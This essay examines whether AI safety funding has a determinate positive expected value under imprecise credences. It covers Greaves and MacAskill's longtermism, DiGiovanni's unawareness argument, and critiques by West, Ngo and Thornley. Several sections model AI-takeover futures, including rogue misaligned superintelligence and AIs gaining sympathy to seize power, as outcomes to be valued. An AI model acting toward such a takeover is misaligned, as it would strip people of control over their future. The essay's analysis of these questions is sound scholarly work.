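All the inputs so far have been positive. Suppose instead that the effect of $100 on the probability of catastrophe ranges from a reduction of 10⁻¹² to an increase of 10⁻¹³. The largest possible reduction is ten times the largest possible increase, but the expected value interval still includes losses at every estimate of the future's size.

| Expected future lives | Most lives saved per $100 | Most lives lost per $100 |
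|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ | 1 trillion | 100 billion |
| 10¹⁸ | 1 million | 100,000 |
| 10¹⁴ | 100 | 10 |

Raising the stakes multiplies both ends of the interval by the same factor. If fewer than 25 billion future lives were at stake, AI safety work would save less than 0.025 lives per $100 on every member of the set, and the funder would prefer bednets. Above 25 billion, AI safety work does better than bednets on some members but is still harmful on others, so the two options become incomparable. No future is large enough to make her prefer AI safety work unless the work lowers the risk on every member. If the reduction ran from 10⁻¹⁴ to 10⁻¹², for example, she would prefer AI safety work once more than 2.5 trillion lives were at stake.

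The same limit applies to a common defense of longtermism. In the Effective Altruism Forum discussion *strong longtermism is simply correct*, one participant says that the argument succeeds even if future people matter only 0.001% as much as present people. This is right on the largest estimate, where the discount reduces a trillion lives to ten million, still far more than bednets save. On the smallest estimate, it reduces 100 lives to 0.001, so the claim depends on the future being large. But the discount also reduces the possible loss from 100 billion lives to one million, which is still large, so the high stakes give no reassurance to someone who worries that AI safety work does harm.

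The argument against an expected benefit of 0.001 lives does not rule out an expected loss of 100 lives. Estimating a very small benefit requires extreme confidence about several inputs, but estimating a loss may require only a slight lean toward harm, such as a 51% chance that the work backfires if backfiring would do as much harm as success would do good.

Greaves and MacAskill's claim does exclude losses if one assumes that a credal set contains every weighted average of its members. A set containing one function on which $100 saves 100 lives and another on which it causes 100 deaths would then also contain a function on which it saves 0.001 lives. But this assumption makes their claim much stronger than it first appears, and the small size of 0.001 is no longer the reason to believe it. They need a reason to think that the work is not harmful in expectation on any reasonable function.

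### Reasons to expect more good than harm

Greaves and MacAskill offer an argument for this when they discuss simple cluelessness. It concerns the intended effect of funding AI safety research, which is to make AI safer, rather than side effects such as a possible change in who is born centuries from now. They write that it would be "overly pessimistic to insist that success is no more likely than counterproductivity." People who spend years trying to solve a problem usually have some idea of what would help, and they can stop when they notice that they are making it worse.

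This supports a positive expected value as long as successes and failures are about equally large. If a typical backfire did three times as much harm as a typical success did good, success would have to be more than three times as likely as a backfire for the expected value to be positive. Under maximality, that would have to be true for every member of the set.

Another part of their case concerns long-term effects. They call a condition of the world a persistent state if the world, once in it, can be expected to stay there for an extremely long time. Examples are human extinction, a world ruled by an AI that has taken power for itself, and a world in which an authoritarian leader has used AI to make his rule permanent. If present work changes which of these states the world settles into, that effect won't fade as the effects of most decisions do, and it is likely to outweigh the ordinary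 side effects of a research grant.

It can outweigh them only if the programme's effects on the different persistent states point the same way or differ enough in size. Research that helps people control AI could make an AI takeover less likely but also give an authoritarian leader a more obedient police force and army. Greaves and MacAskill include policy work to promote cooperation between countries and companies alongside technical research, and a funder could support both. In their takeover scenarios, the future may contain a vast number of beings, many of them AIs with moral status. The size of the loss then depends on how much worse those lives would be than the ones they replaced.

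In his 2022 book *What We Owe the Future*, MacAskill also argues for optimism about a future that people control, on the grounds that people sometimes benefit others for its own sake but rarely harm them for its own sake. If so, keeping people in control makes good outcomes more likely than bad ones. One objection is that causing harm is easier than doing good, so the side effects of people pursuing their own interests tend to be bad. MacAskill's argument is about what people aim at, so a credence function in the set could assign a high probability to his claim and also to side effects being mostly bad.

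According to DiGiovanni, Carl Shulman, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith and the writer Matthew Adelstein have argued that mainstream work on existential risk remains a good choice even after accounting for its more speculative effects. He thinks they need to make the case much more carefully. *Optimistic Longtermism and Suspicious Judgment Calls*, a forum post, takes a similar view. It says that none of the arguments for or against such optimism is decisive, so people have to weigh them by judgment, and it suggests asking how reliable that judgment is. Doubting it doesn't support pessimism, which relies on the same kind of judgment. But if the judgment is unreliable, it is hard to defend a set containing only probability functions that favour AI safety work.

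A defender who can't show directly whether the work lowers or raises risk can recommend finding out more. Greaves and MacAskill point out that society could fund research into which interventions help, or save its money until it knows. Acting now on the earlier programme, which would either lower or raise the risk by two units, is worth between −0.4 and 0.8 units. If a free study revealed in time whether the programme would work, the funder could go ahead only if it would, and this option would be worth between 0.8 and 1.4 units. The study would be better than either acting now or doing nothing on every credence in her set.

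In practice, research costs money, gives unclear answers and may have harmful side effects, and later decision-makers may ignore it. DiGiovanni agrees that anyone who thinks such cautious options avoid the problem should choose them over more popular interventions, but he doubts that these options avoid it.

Greaves and MacAskill can also defend longtermism without showing that any one programme has a positive effect. If a programme greatly increases the risk on one member of the set, then a programme with the opposite effect would greatly reduce it on that member. So it may be true on every member that *some* available programme does far more good than bednets, even though no single programme does so on all of them. Greaves and MacAskill leave open whether that would make their thesis true. A funder who follows maximality would still have no programme that she prefers to bednets. Under E-admissibility,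 she would have to reject bednets, but could choose any programme that was best on some member.

### Whether unforeseen effects cancel out

Everyone in this debate accepts that the most important effects of AI safety work may be ones nobody has thought of. Philosophers call this unawareness, a term that also covers possibilities people have conceived of only in outline. Greaves and MacAskill illustrate it with would-be longtermists in the Middle Ages, who might have tried to improve the far future by spreading Christianity, perhaps by force, without considering the benefits of science.

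They give three reasons why unawareness doesn't call for a different kind of analysis. First, thinking in broad categories is like lacking any other information. More detail might change the estimate, but one still has to choose with what one has. Second, anyone who suspects that possibilities are missing can add a "catchall" for everything else. Third, options that nobody has thought of can't make the known options worse, so a lower bound on what the best option could achieve still holds. A later version of the paper in *Essays on Longtermism* (2025), edited by Greaves, Jacob Barrett and David Thorstad, replies along the same lines.

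The point about missing options is correct, but missing consequences can make a known option worse. DiGiovanni also rejects the comparison with ordinary uncertainty. Someone betting on a die can list the outcomes and value each one, but nobody can do that for outcomes they have never imagined or can barely describe. Grouping those outcomes into a catchall doesn't solve this, because any exact value for it would be arbitrary.

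Zero may seem the natural value for effects that people cannot estimate. MacAskill, quoted by DiGiovanni, says that the chance of doing harm through "weird butterfly effects" cancels out the chance of doing even more good than expected, so people can return to the effects they can estimate. Soares similarly leaves his credence in an outcome unchanged if he has no reason to think unforeseeable events make it more or less likely, though he expects his credence to move more in the future.

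MacAskill was talking about changes in who gets born over thousands of years, and Greaves also thinks that effects cancel in cases of this kind. DiGiovanni objects to extending this to every unforeseen effect. He argues that not knowing whether the unknown effects are good or bad overall doesn't show that they balance exactly. When people discover a new consideration, it should also change what they expect of those they haven't yet discovered, so the unknown effects no longer balance in expectation.

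Suppose a funder believes that the unknown effects of safety research are neutral on average. She then learns that the research may help companies build more powerful AI sooner. She can include this effect in her estimate, but she also has to decide what it implies about the effects that remain unknown. One hidden harm may be a sign of others, or harms may attract more attention than benefits, so that most of the undiscovered effects are good. These reasons would balance exactly only by coincidence.

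Soares's remark is the start of an answer. A balanced estimate can be reasonable even if the next discovery is certain to change it. If the funder thinks a discovery is equally likely to raise or lower her estimate of the remaining effects by four units, she can coherently estimate them at zero now, just as she can coherently have a credence of 0.5 that a coin landed heads before anyone looks. The later change doesn't show that she was wrong to estimate zero.

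Researchers have already found many ways in which safety work might backfire or bring unexpected benefits. If each is evidence about the rest, there is no reason why a funder's estimate should still be zero. Robi Rahman, a commenter on DiGiovanni's post, saw this as good news because if discoveries show which way our estimates are biased, we can correct them and act. DiGiovanni replied that the discoveries suggest several directions at once, with no clear way to combine them, so they provide some evidence but don't establish a particular bias.

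His reply is convincing against exact cancellation, but Greaves and MacAskill don't need the cancellation to be exact. Suppose the known effects of a programme add up to an expected reduction of 10 units. If every member of the funder's set puts the expected contribution of the unknown effects somewhere between −3 and 5, the total runs from 7 to 15, and she should still fund the programme. She loses her preference for funding only if some reasonable member puts the unknown effects at −10 or worse. Breaking the symmetry doesn't establish that, because a discovery could shift her estimate of the unknown effects only slightly. But defenders of AI safety work can't assume that the shift is small, because the medieval longtermists' missing consideration was more important than anything they had taken into account.

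## The case that the sign of AI safety work is indeterminate

Anthony DiGiovanni, a researcher at the Center on Long-Term Risk, thinks nobody can put useful limits on the unknown effects of AI safety work. The work does more good than harm on some reasonable probability functions and more harm than good on others, and he sees no justified way for a funder to discard either group. He concludes that funding the work and not funding it are incomparable for someone who cares only about the impartial good, and he thinks the same about bednets and any other use of the money.

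DiGiovanni first made this "unawareness argument" in a series of posts in 2025 and restated it in June 2026 to attract criticism. The Effective Altruism Forum then held a prize competition for critiques. According to *Announcing: Cluelessness Critiques Competition*, the argument had until then received little public response and no definitive critique.

### The three premises

The normative premise, from DiGiovanni, is that a funder may prefer one action to another on impartial grounds only if she in some sense expects that an idealized version of herself, who could add up all the possible consequences, would give the first a higher expected value. A rule of thumb that favors the action can justify her preference only if she has reason to believe that the rule tracks those consequences.

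DiGiovanni explained to one of the competition's entrants that expecting this is different from knowing it. An idealized observer might understand the physics of a coin toss well enough to be certain of heads or certain of tails. The person tossing the coin finds the two equally plausible, so they can have a credence of about 0.5. He adds that the argument could work without the idealized self. Impartial altruists care about every detail of what happens to everyone, but they can picture the future only in rough outline, so any comparison they make has to account somehow for the details they haven't pictured.

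The conceptual premise is that if a funder's understanding of two actions is coarse enough, she has no argument for expecting the idealized verdict to favor either one or to be a tie. Its two parts are that she shouldn't give the actions exact expected values, and that she shouldn't always force herself to make even a non-numerical best guess about which is better.

One critic objected to the first part of the premise, arguing that one credence may be best supported even if a person doesn't know how to arrive at it. DiGiovanni replied that his claim is about the support itself. When he compares two exact credences, the reasons don't seem to favor either, even counting intuitions that are hard to put into words. That is plausible for 0.61 and 0.62. But the second part of the premise needs a stronger claim, because a funder who can't choose between those two numbers may still be sure that the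 right credence is above 0.5.

The empirical premise is that our understanding of any two actions is this coarse. DiGiovanni notes that the premise isn't purely empirical, since people can agree on the facts but disagree about how much imprecision the facts justify. He said that humans are probably clueless about every pair of actions at present, but that much more evidence and better theories might change this for some pairs.

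If all three premises are true, nobody is justified in preferring any action to another on impartial grounds. DiGiovanni says he is relatively confused about the normative premise and the rule against best guesses, and he expects criticism of those two to be the most useful. But for AI safety, much depends on the empirical premise, because someone can accept that expected values are imprecise and still think, as Greaves and MacAskill do, that every reasonable member of the set favors AI safety work.

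### Expected value with an incomplete list of outcomes

DiGiovanni (2025), in *3. Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness*, constructs a version of expected value for people who know that their picture of the future is crude and has gaps. The calculation has four steps:

1. List the hypotheses one is aware of, and add a catch-all for every possible world that they leave out. In his example, a misaligned superintelligence (a vastly capable AI whose goals conflict with people's) takes over, or a superintelligence takes over on behalf of either relatively benevolent or relatively malevolent humans.
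2. Describe finer versions of each hypothesis. A misaligned superintelligence might fill the reachable universe with paperclips, or it might take over but leave humans 1% of the universe.
3. Give each finer version an exact value. Since the evidence doesn't settle how likely the versions are, keep a set of probability distributions over them. One distribution might give the paperclip version 80% of the weight and another might give it 20%.
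4. Calculate the expected value of each action under every distribution and apply maximality, so that a preference requires every distribution to agree.

The first three steps add imprecision about how good each outcome is. Suppose the paperclip future is worth 0 and the future in which humans keep 1% is worth 10. A misaligned takeover then has an expected value of 2 on the first distribution and 8 on the second. Suppose also that a safety programme is certain to move one percentage point of probability from a takeover to another future worth exactly 5. The programme gains 0.03 on the first distribution and loses 0.03 on the second. The funder therefore has no preference between funding it and not funding it, even though she knows exactly how much it lowers the risk of a takeover.

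DiGiovanni points out that imprecise credences in the versions of each broad hypothesis are therefore enough for his argument, even if credences in the broad hypotheses themselves are precise. He admits that the exact values in the third step are arbitrary, but he considers the model the least bad way to formalize vague beliefs. He includes many distributions so that no single arbitrary choice determines the result.

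### Two sources of imprecision

These steps don't require the set to be wide, but DiGiovanni gives two reasons why it should be. He credits the main points to his colleague Jesse Clifton.

The first concerns how people come to think of hypotheses. Suppose a funder supports a campaign for the welfare of digital minds (AI systems that may have experiences), then realizes that the campaign might help misaligned AIs take over by winning them public sympathy. To infer anything from this about the effects that are still unknown, she needs to know how likely she was to discover a harm of this kind if most of those effects were good, and how likely if most were bad.

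DiGiovanni thinks she has almost nothing to base these likelihoods on. People eager to act may find it easier to think of reasons to act, while people averse to risk may find it easier to think of dangers. What occurs to them also depends on their interests, chance conversations and the assumptions of their community.

Bias in which considerations come to mind can greatly affect how favorable a programme looks. Suppose the funder has thought of ten equally important considerations about a programme, seven favorable and three unfavorable, and that these are a small part of the total. If both kinds come to mind equally easily, about 70% of the considerations she has missed are favorable. The figure falls to about 44% if favorable ones come to mind three times as easily, and rises to about 88% if unfavorable ones do. Someone with precise credences would average over the possible biases, but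 DiGiovanni sees no basis for choosing the weights or for assuming that the biases cancel out.

The second reason is that sorting every possible future into categories would avoid the catch-all but still leave very different futures in each category. The categories could depend on whether people succeed in aligning AI with human values, whether one AI system or several become dominant, and similar questions. Each yes-or-no question doubles the number of categories, so ten questions give 1,024 and twenty give more than a million. People can therefore consider only a few questions.

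In the digital minds example, a category might specify that it is hard to tell which AI systems have experiences, that most people want to keep AIs under tight control, and that misaligned AIs cooperate more with people who treat them well. The campaign could prevent terrible mistreatment and encourage cooperation, or weaken the measures that control AIs. The category leaves open details that determine which effect is larger, such as *how much* more the AIs cooperate. Each category therefore needs its own small catch-all.

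Coarse descriptions don't always prevent a comparison. DiGiovanni agrees that someone can believe a very muscular man can lift more than they can without knowing how much either of them can lift. A comparison is possible if the difference between two options is large relative to the imprecision about each. The difference isn't obviously large for the digital minds campaign, but many people think it is for research that might prevent an AI from seizing power, because an AI takeover seems so clearly bad.

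### Knowing what is bad and knowing how to prevent it

DiGiovanni answers that a funder needs to know more than how bad an outcome is. He distinguishes two conditions, using a framework he credits to Anni Leskelä.

An intervention has *outcome robustness* if pushing its target in the intended direction would make the world better overall. DiGiovanni doubts that even preventing an AI takeover meets this condition. Humans may colonize space if they keep power, and misaligned AIs may do the same if they take over. The two kinds of colonization could differ in many ways that affect their value, including how the colonizers treat any alien civilizations they meet.

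An intervention has *implementation robustness* if it pushes the target in the intended direction and has no other effects that might outweigh this. Safety research could fail the first condition if it made AI companies complacent and so made a takeover more likely. It could fail the second if it reduced the risk of a takeover but intensified a race between countries that ended in a war with new weapons of mass destruction.

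People who work on existential risk often pick a terrible outcome, study its causes and support whatever seems likely to prevent it. DiGiovanni thinks it is easy to check one condition and forget the other. He says in *Musings on non-consequentialist altruism under deep unawareness* that proposals for reducing extinction risk don't seem to meet the first half of implementation robustness, and that even if they did, their side effects on animal suffering would arguably undermine the second half.

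The second half of the condition is very hard to meet when side effects include changes in what other people do. Suppose a programme reduces risk by one unit on every member of a funder's set, but hires researchers who would otherwise have worked on a different project. If that project would have reduced risk by anything from −4 to 6 units, the programme's net effect ranges from −5 to 5 units, so its sign is no longer clear, even though the sign of the displaced project was unclear too.

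DiGiovanni notes that we can justify an intervention with side effects if we have reason to think those effects are good overall or smaller than the intended benefit. His case study illustrates how hard he thinks it is to find such a reason.

### Four futures

The case study examines technical research intended to stop advanced AI systems from taking power. DiGiovanni supposes that the world may soon settle into one of four lasting states, much like Greaves and MacAskill's persistent states, and that the research matters mainly because it changes their probabilities. In the first three, a civilization from Earth colonizes space under values fixed by rogue AIs, by relatively benevolent humans, or by relatively malevolent humans. The fourth state, "other", covers everything else, including wars that prevent anyone from leaving Earth.

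The value of doing the research, compared with not doing it, is the sum over the four outcomes of the change in probability times the value of the outcome:

Δp(rogue) × V(rogue) + Δp(benevolent) × V(benevolent) + Δp(malevolent) × V(malevolent) + Δp(other) × V(other)

The four changes sum to zero, because any probability one outcome loses goes to the others. In his first set of numbers, the research works as intended and reduces the probability of the rogue outcome by two percentage points.

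| Outcome | Change in probability | Value | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rogue AI | −0.020 | 0.7 | −0.0140 |
| Benevolent humans | +0.010 | 2.0 | +0.0200 |
| Malevolent humans | +0.001 | −0.2 | −0.0002 |
| Other | +0.009 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 0 | | +0.0058 |

The total is positive, so the research does more good than harm. DiGiovanni then lowers the value of the benevolent future from 2.0 to 0.2. One possible reason for the lower value is that even well-meaning people might reason badly about ethics before permanently fixing their values. The contribution of that future falls to +0.0020 and the total to −0.0122. With the other numbers unchanged, the total changes sign when the benevolent future is worth 1.42.

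He presents this as a test of outcome robustness, asking whether the benevolent future is better or worse than the rogue one. But the threshold of 1.42 is about twice the rogue future's value of 0.7. A benevolent future worth 1.0 would be clearly better than the rogue one, yet the research would still do harm, because only half of the probability taken from the rogue outcome goes to benevolent humans. Nearly all of the rest goes to "other", which is worth nothing here. If all of that probability went to benevolent humans, the threshold would be 0.7. The result therefore depends as much on what replaces an AI takeover as on how good a benevolent future would be.

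In another pair of cases, the effect on the risk itself changes direction.

| Outcome | Value | Change if risk falls | Change if risk rises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rogue AI | 0 | −0.005 | +0.005 |
| Benevolent humans | 0.6 | +0.010 | +0.010 |
| Malevolent humans | −0.1 | +0.005 | +0.005 |
| Other | 0.5 | −0.010 | −0.020 |
| Total value | | +0.0005 | −0.0045 |

The research is slightly beneficial if it lowers the risk of a rogue outcome by half a percentage point, and harmful if it raises the risk by the same amount. It has to lower the risk by more than 0.4 percentage points to do any good. If it left that risk unchanged and the other probabilities adjusted to match, the total would be −0.002, because the research would still move probability away from "other", which is worth 0.5, and partly toward malevolent humans. On these numbers, a funder could be certain that the research makes a rogue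 outcome less likely and still be wrong to conclude that it makes the world better.

Dividing every change by the same number doesn't change the sign of the total, so the sign would be the same even though two percentage points is far larger than the 0.001% that Greaves and MacAskill expect from $1 billion.

### What would justify narrower ranges

DiGiovanni calls his ranges "wild guesses". The change in the probability of a rogue outcome runs from −0.02 to 0.01. He values a rogue future at 0 to 1, a benevolent one at 0.2 to 2, a malevolent one at −0.5 to 0.1 and "other" at −0.2 to 1.5. Because these are guesses, the calculation shows only that the sign of the research is indeterminate if the ranges are reasonable. A funder who disagrees has to defend narrower ones.

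She could start by settling the value of a rogue future, but that alone would not settle the sign. If she thinks that AIs which took power would create nothing of value, she can set it to 0. With the probability changes in the first table, the total is then positive, at 0.0018, even when the benevolent future is worth only 0.2. But that figure is for the case where "other" is worth 0. If "other" is worth −0.2, the total is exactly zero, and if the malevolent future is also worth −0.5, the total is slightly negative.

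A more promising approach is to ask whether the values of the two futures vary together. DiGiovanni treats them as independent to keep the model simple, which lets him combine a bad human future with a fairly good AI one. But whatever makes one future worth little may do the same to the other. For example, large civilizations may contain little happiness, whoever runs them. Suppose the benevolent future is worth at least three times as much as the rogue one on every member of the funder's set. If the other numbers in the first table stay the same, the research is then beneficial on every member, even though the benevolent future may still be worth anything from 0.2 to 2. As with the two programmes whose intervals overlapped, the funder can rank the options without knowing the exact value of either.

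She would need a reason to believe in such a link, and DiGiovanni offers reasons to doubt it. Humans might be an unusually stubborn species that fixes its values with too little reflection, and AIs might reflect more carefully or cooperate better. That would make a human future worse without making an AI future worse. But his doubts are also speculative, and someone who finds them weak could leave such combinations out of her set.

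Evidence could narrow some of the ranges more easily than others. Studying how AI companies respond to new safeguards might reveal whether they become complacent, which bears on the change in risk. It would do little to settle whether a future run by humans is ten times better than one run by AIs or slightly worse, since that depends partly on ethics and on how civilizations develop over very long periods.

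The dispute is then about which distributions belong in the set. In *AMA*, a question-and-answer thread on the Effective Altruism Forum in July 2026, a participant asked DiGiovanni whether the set should contain every distribution that the evidence doesn't exclude or only those that some definite consideration supports. He chose neither, and said he would try to set credences the way someone with precise credences does. Whenever the choice among several distributions seemed arbitrary, he would include them all. He added that nobody has a complete standard for setting credences, precise or imprecise.

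The participant pressed DiGiovanni on Joyce's urn of matched coins, where symmetry makes the right credence exactly one half. The participant suggested that unknown considerations might deserve the same treatment until someone finds a reason to think they lean one way. DiGiovanni replied that a person can have general reasons to expect an imbalance, such as biases in what occurs to people, without being able to name any of the unknown considerations.

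That is fair, but the participant was right to ask next whether those biases justify only a limited spread. In the example with ten considerations, suppose the funder can argue that favorable ones come to mind at most twice as easily as unfavorable ones. At least 54% of those she has missed are then favorable. She only needs to know that her bias isn't too large, not which way it runs. She still has a reason to support the programme if the missing considerations are also no more important than the ones she knows, a condition she needs because one huge unknown harm could outweigh many small benefits.

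DiGiovanni thinks that options are incomparable unless someone can argue for tighter limits on the credences, and that such an argument would have to meet a high standard. Greaves and MacAskill start from the observation that people who try to solve a problem usually do better than chance. Neither starting point follows from the formal model, which gives a clear answer only after someone has chosen the ranges of credences.

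### West's reply: thinking that isn't finished

In his competition entry, *Unawareness as a computational constraint*, West (2026) suggests a way to find the limits. He argues that people are often unaware of a consequence because they haven't had time to work it out from facts they already know.

Suppose a woman knows that people who give up beef partly switch to eating smaller animals, and that smaller animals spend more days on factory farms per calorie. If she has never put the two facts together, she may think a campaign against beef is clearly good for animals. When someone points out the connection, she is right to change her estimate, even though she has received no new evidence about the world. West thinks unawareness is largely unfinished reasoning of this kind, and that people can estimate how much of it remains.

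Let *v* be her current estimate of how much better one action is than another. West assumes that she can't predict the direction in which further thought will move this estimate, because if she could, she should move it already. Let *R* be the expected total of the squared changes still to come. A standard result in probability theory, Cantelli's inequality, then limits the chance that unlimited reflection would reverse her ranking:

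P(reversal) ≤ 1 / (1 + v²/R)

If *v* is 3 and *R* is 1, the chance of a reversal is at most 10%. If *v* is 10, it is at most about 1%. If *v*² equals *R*, the limit is 50%, which is too high to be useful.

She can estimate *R* from how much her view has changed so far. If the changes have been getting smaller, the remaining ones are probably small too, and a sudden large change should raise her estimate of *R* again. This works if people tend to think first of the considerations they judge most important, an assumption West calls the key controversial claim. Someone choosing between two research projects will ask how useful the results would be long before asking which project her friend Bob finds cooler. Even if Bob became an influential politician and his opinion turned out to matter most, she was right to consider it last, given what she knew.

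West's practical example is Stockfish, a leading chess program. It searches in rounds, looking further ahead each time, and when it stops depends partly on how often its preferred move has changed. In one position West describes, the preferred move changes in round 16, so the search continues. It changes back in round 18 and stays the same through round 20, and the program then plays it. Past reversals are evidence of more to come, as DiGiovanni says of altruism, but Stockfish uses this evidence to set how much longer it searches, and it still chooses a move.

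A commenter objected that chess programs' evaluations can be trusted because designers have tuned them on huge numbers of games, whereas no one has practiced on anything like the far future. West answered that the inequality holds whatever the distribution, but he conceded that the estimate of *R* depends on the distribution and deserves some skepticism. He also accepts that the limit may be large, and that a best guess can be quite bad even after all the thinking is done.

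DiGiovanni's reply to another critic is also relevant to West's assumption. The critic had argued from the same principle, that people shouldn't be able to predict how their estimates will change. DiGiovanni replied that an imprecise estimate can go up, go down, stay the same or change in an ambiguous direction, even though each member of the set obeys the principle.

Each member therefore has its own *v* and *R* in West's inequality. Suppose *v* is 3 for one member and −3 for another, and *R* is 1 for both. The chance that further thought would reverse the verdict is then at most 10% for each member, but the verdicts are opposite. The funder can conclude from the inequality that neither verdict is likely to change, but not which one to follow. The inequality helps her only if she already has a single estimate or all the members agree on the sign.

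West thinks that once the reasoning is finished, ordinary uncertainty about the world remains, which precise probabilities naturally suit. But Joyce's case for credal sets was about that kind of uncertainty. Thinking longer doesn't add evidence about whether a larger population makes extinction more likely. Some unawareness also comes from missing knowledge rather than unfinished reasoning. A participant in *AMA* mentioned the alchemists who discovered gunpowder while looking for a way to live forever. Even a perfect reasoner with only their knowledge could hardly have foreseen modern warfare.

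West's method is still useful against part of DiGiovanni's case. If years of argument about a programme have changed people's minds less and less, that is evidence that further argument alone won't uncover a decisive objection. In the same thread, West said that altruists' debates mostly seem to him to be more precise versions of the ones they had a decade ago. DiGiovanni replied that people who heard of a risk early on may have underrated it because they couldn't yet picture how it would come about, and that such cases also count as unawareness. On that definition, it is much harder to tell when a debate has settled, since a risk already on everyone's list may still change the answer.

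### Ngo's objection: ordinary decisions

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, objects that people face the same difficulties in everyday life. They have no precise model of what their choices will lead to, and many possible consequences never occur to them. Presumably they aren't clueless about how to live, so he doubts that these difficulties make them clueless about how to improve the future.

DiGiovanni answers that the degree of coarseness matters. A person's understanding is too coarse when the comparison between two options depends on arbitrary choices about how to fill in the missing details. Familiar decisions, such as the one in Dickens's sandwich example, usually don't depend on such choices, because people can rely on knowledge and experience that they lack for the far future.

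The threshold applies to goals as well as actions. If someone asks whether eating the sandwich makes the whole future better, and not just whether it will satisfy her hunger, DiGiovanni thinks she is as clueless as the funder. This doesn't surprise him, because over the whole future the side effects of any act dwarf its intended effects. He also rejects Greaves's simple cases, so he would say the same about helping the old lady across the road. He accepts that he could compare the options in one critic's invented example of someone trapped in a box, but he can't think of a real case like it.

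Ngo replies that people also make personal decisions in unprecedented circumstances. Someone in the 1700s deciding whether to emigrate to America had one chance and little idea of what awaited them. Ngo thinks people in such situations can reasonably rely on instincts they can't justify, because some process shaped those instincts to serve them well. People have cooperative instincts too, such as honesty, and following them may help humanity avoid conflict even if nobody can model the result.

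DiGiovanni isn't sure that the emigrants had better reasons for one choice than for the other, at least if they cared about the distant future. He also thinks the feedback that shaped human instincts concerned survival and cooperation in small groups. That feedback gives people some reason to trust their instincts on those matters but much less reason to trust them about a world with superintelligent AI.

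His distinction explains why doubt about the far future needn't extend to everyday choices, such as what to have for lunch. It is less helpful for decisions between these extremes, including many about AI safety. A funder who wants to prevent an AI takeover in the next ten years understands some of the mechanisms and gets some feedback, for instance from tests of whether a safeguard works. Whether the comparison still depends on arbitrary choices is a matter of judgment, and two careful people could disagree about whether it would be arbitrary to place the value of a benevolent future above the threshold of 1.42.

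Ngo also asked what would happen if there were a theory of society and politics about as good as twentieth-century economics. In *AMA*, DiGiovanni said he suspects people founding AI safety movements would still be clueless, though he found it hard to imagine such a theory in detail. He thinks enough information and good enough models could in principle justify a preference, even if no one had observed the far future. But success at predicting a few years ahead might not carry over to the far future, and a theory that captured the relevant mechanisms directly would have to simplify an enormous number of them without losing the ones that determine the sign. He thinks sufficiently advanced AI might manage this, or some of the necessary information might remain out of reach for any reasoner.

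## Keeping the set but replacing or supplementing maximality

DiGiovanni's conclusion depends on a credal set in which some members imply a good expected value for AI safety work and others a bad one, and on a rule that lets any one member block a preference. People who accept the set can still question the rule.

Some did so in the 2026 competition for critiques of his argument, which drew 76 entries. The judges were DiGiovanni, his colleague Jesse Clifton, and Mogensen. They saw some promise in the winning essays but said their minds had not changed significantly, and they did not award an additional prize of up to $50,000. All three had helped make the case for cluelessness, so their verdict matters less than their reasons. Two of the winning essays accept imprecise beliefs and try to get more guidance from them.

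### Tossing a coin between two grants

In the four-option example, maximality permits the Sure grant, which is worth 0.5 at every *p*, the chance that publishing safety work speeds up the race between AI developers. In an essay for the EA Forum's *Cluelessness Critiques Week* (2026), the philosopher Elliott Thornley points out that people in this position can also randomize. The funder could toss a fair coin and make Grant A on heads and Grant B on tails. Grant A is worth 10 − 20*p* and Grant B is worth 20*p* − 8, so the toss has an expected value of 1 at every *p*. That is twice the value of the Sure grant on every member of her set, so once she counts the toss among her options, maximality forbids the Sure grant.

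In general, if an option is best on no member of the set, some randomized choice has a higher expected value on every member. (Thornley takes this theorem from a 1984 paper by the economist David Pearce. It assumes that the list of options is finite and that the set is closed and contains every weighted average of its members.) So DiGiovanni's premises could all be true and his conclusion false, because the funder would be justified in preferring the coin toss to the Sure grant. A critic only has to find one option that is best on no member to refute him.

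Thornley recommends choosing an option that is uniquely best on at least one member of the set, since no other option, randomized or not, can be better than it on every member. Tossing the coin never meets this condition, because the value of a lottery is an average of the values of the options in it and so can't exceed the highest of them. To find an option that does, the funder can ask herself what probability she would give if forced to name one, and then choose the option with the highest expected value on that probability. If she would say 0.4, she makes Grant A, and if she would say 0.5, she makes Grant B.

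Thornley wrote that his rule leaves clueless people almost where they began, maximizing expected value on a single probability function. A commenter objected that someone following the rule could use one function today and another tomorrow, and would choose an option only because she had to choose something. Thornley agreed that he may have overstated the similarity.

Clifton found the argument neat, but he doubts that being best on one function in a person's set is a strong reason to choose an option. Continuing to work for a relatively responsible AI company might be best on one function but terrible on another, on which leaving to campaign for a pause in AI development is better. He doesn't think such weak support should override other moral views, for example when common-sense morality strongly favors an option that is best on no function in the set. Thornley accepts that such an option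 may be permissible once other moral views count too.

Clifton also objects to requiring a preference for the coin toss. Once the coin lands heads, the funder is choosing between Grant A and the Sure grant, and she has no preference between them. The same is true of Grant B if it lands tails. As with Hare's boxes, she would be acting on a preference she knows she will lose. One stranger case is a lottery with a 51% chance of the coin toss and a 49% chance of No grant. It is worth 0.51 at every *p*, so maximality requires her to prefer it to the Sure grant, although the Sure grant is better than No grant on every member of the set.

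One way to avoid this is to add probability functions on which the coin and the race are connected. Suppose the race speeds up with probability 0.6 if the coin lands heads and 0.2 if it lands tails. The toss then leads to Grant A when A is worth −2 and to Grant B when B is worth −4, so the toss is worth −3 on average and no longer beats the Sure grant on every function in the set. Thornley replied that nobody who thought carefully about a fair coin would believe the two were connected. Clifton answered that the added functions might describe only how she should choose, not what she believes.

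If the grants are divisible, the funder can avoid the difficulty by spending half her money on each. This is also worth 1 at every *p* if half a grant does half as much good, and it involves no coin flip whose result could change her mind. Thornley credits Michael St. Jules with the similar point that a portfolio can be better than doing nothing on every member of the set even when no single project in it is.

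In practice, nobody can list all the members of their set, so Thornley proposed a shortcut for spotting options that are best on none of them. Someone considering giving $5 to the Make-A-Wish Foundation could also give $4.99 or $5.01. He argued that she could hardly believe, on reflection, that $5 was better than both, because she would have to believe that something special happens at exactly that amount. He concluded that giving $5 is best on no member, and that some randomized choice must therefore be better.

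Thornley's shortcut fails as he stated it. A commenter noted that $5 might tie with the other amounts, and an option that ties for first still counts as best. Suppose the Sure grant were worth exactly 1. It would tie with Grants A and B at *p* = 0.45 and be worse than one of them at every other value. But no lottery between A and B would be better than it on every member, since every such lottery is worth exactly 1 at 0.45. Thornley conceded the point and now suggests asking whether reflection could ever lead the donor to rank $5 first or joint first. He thinks the answer is still no, but says this is much harder to test.

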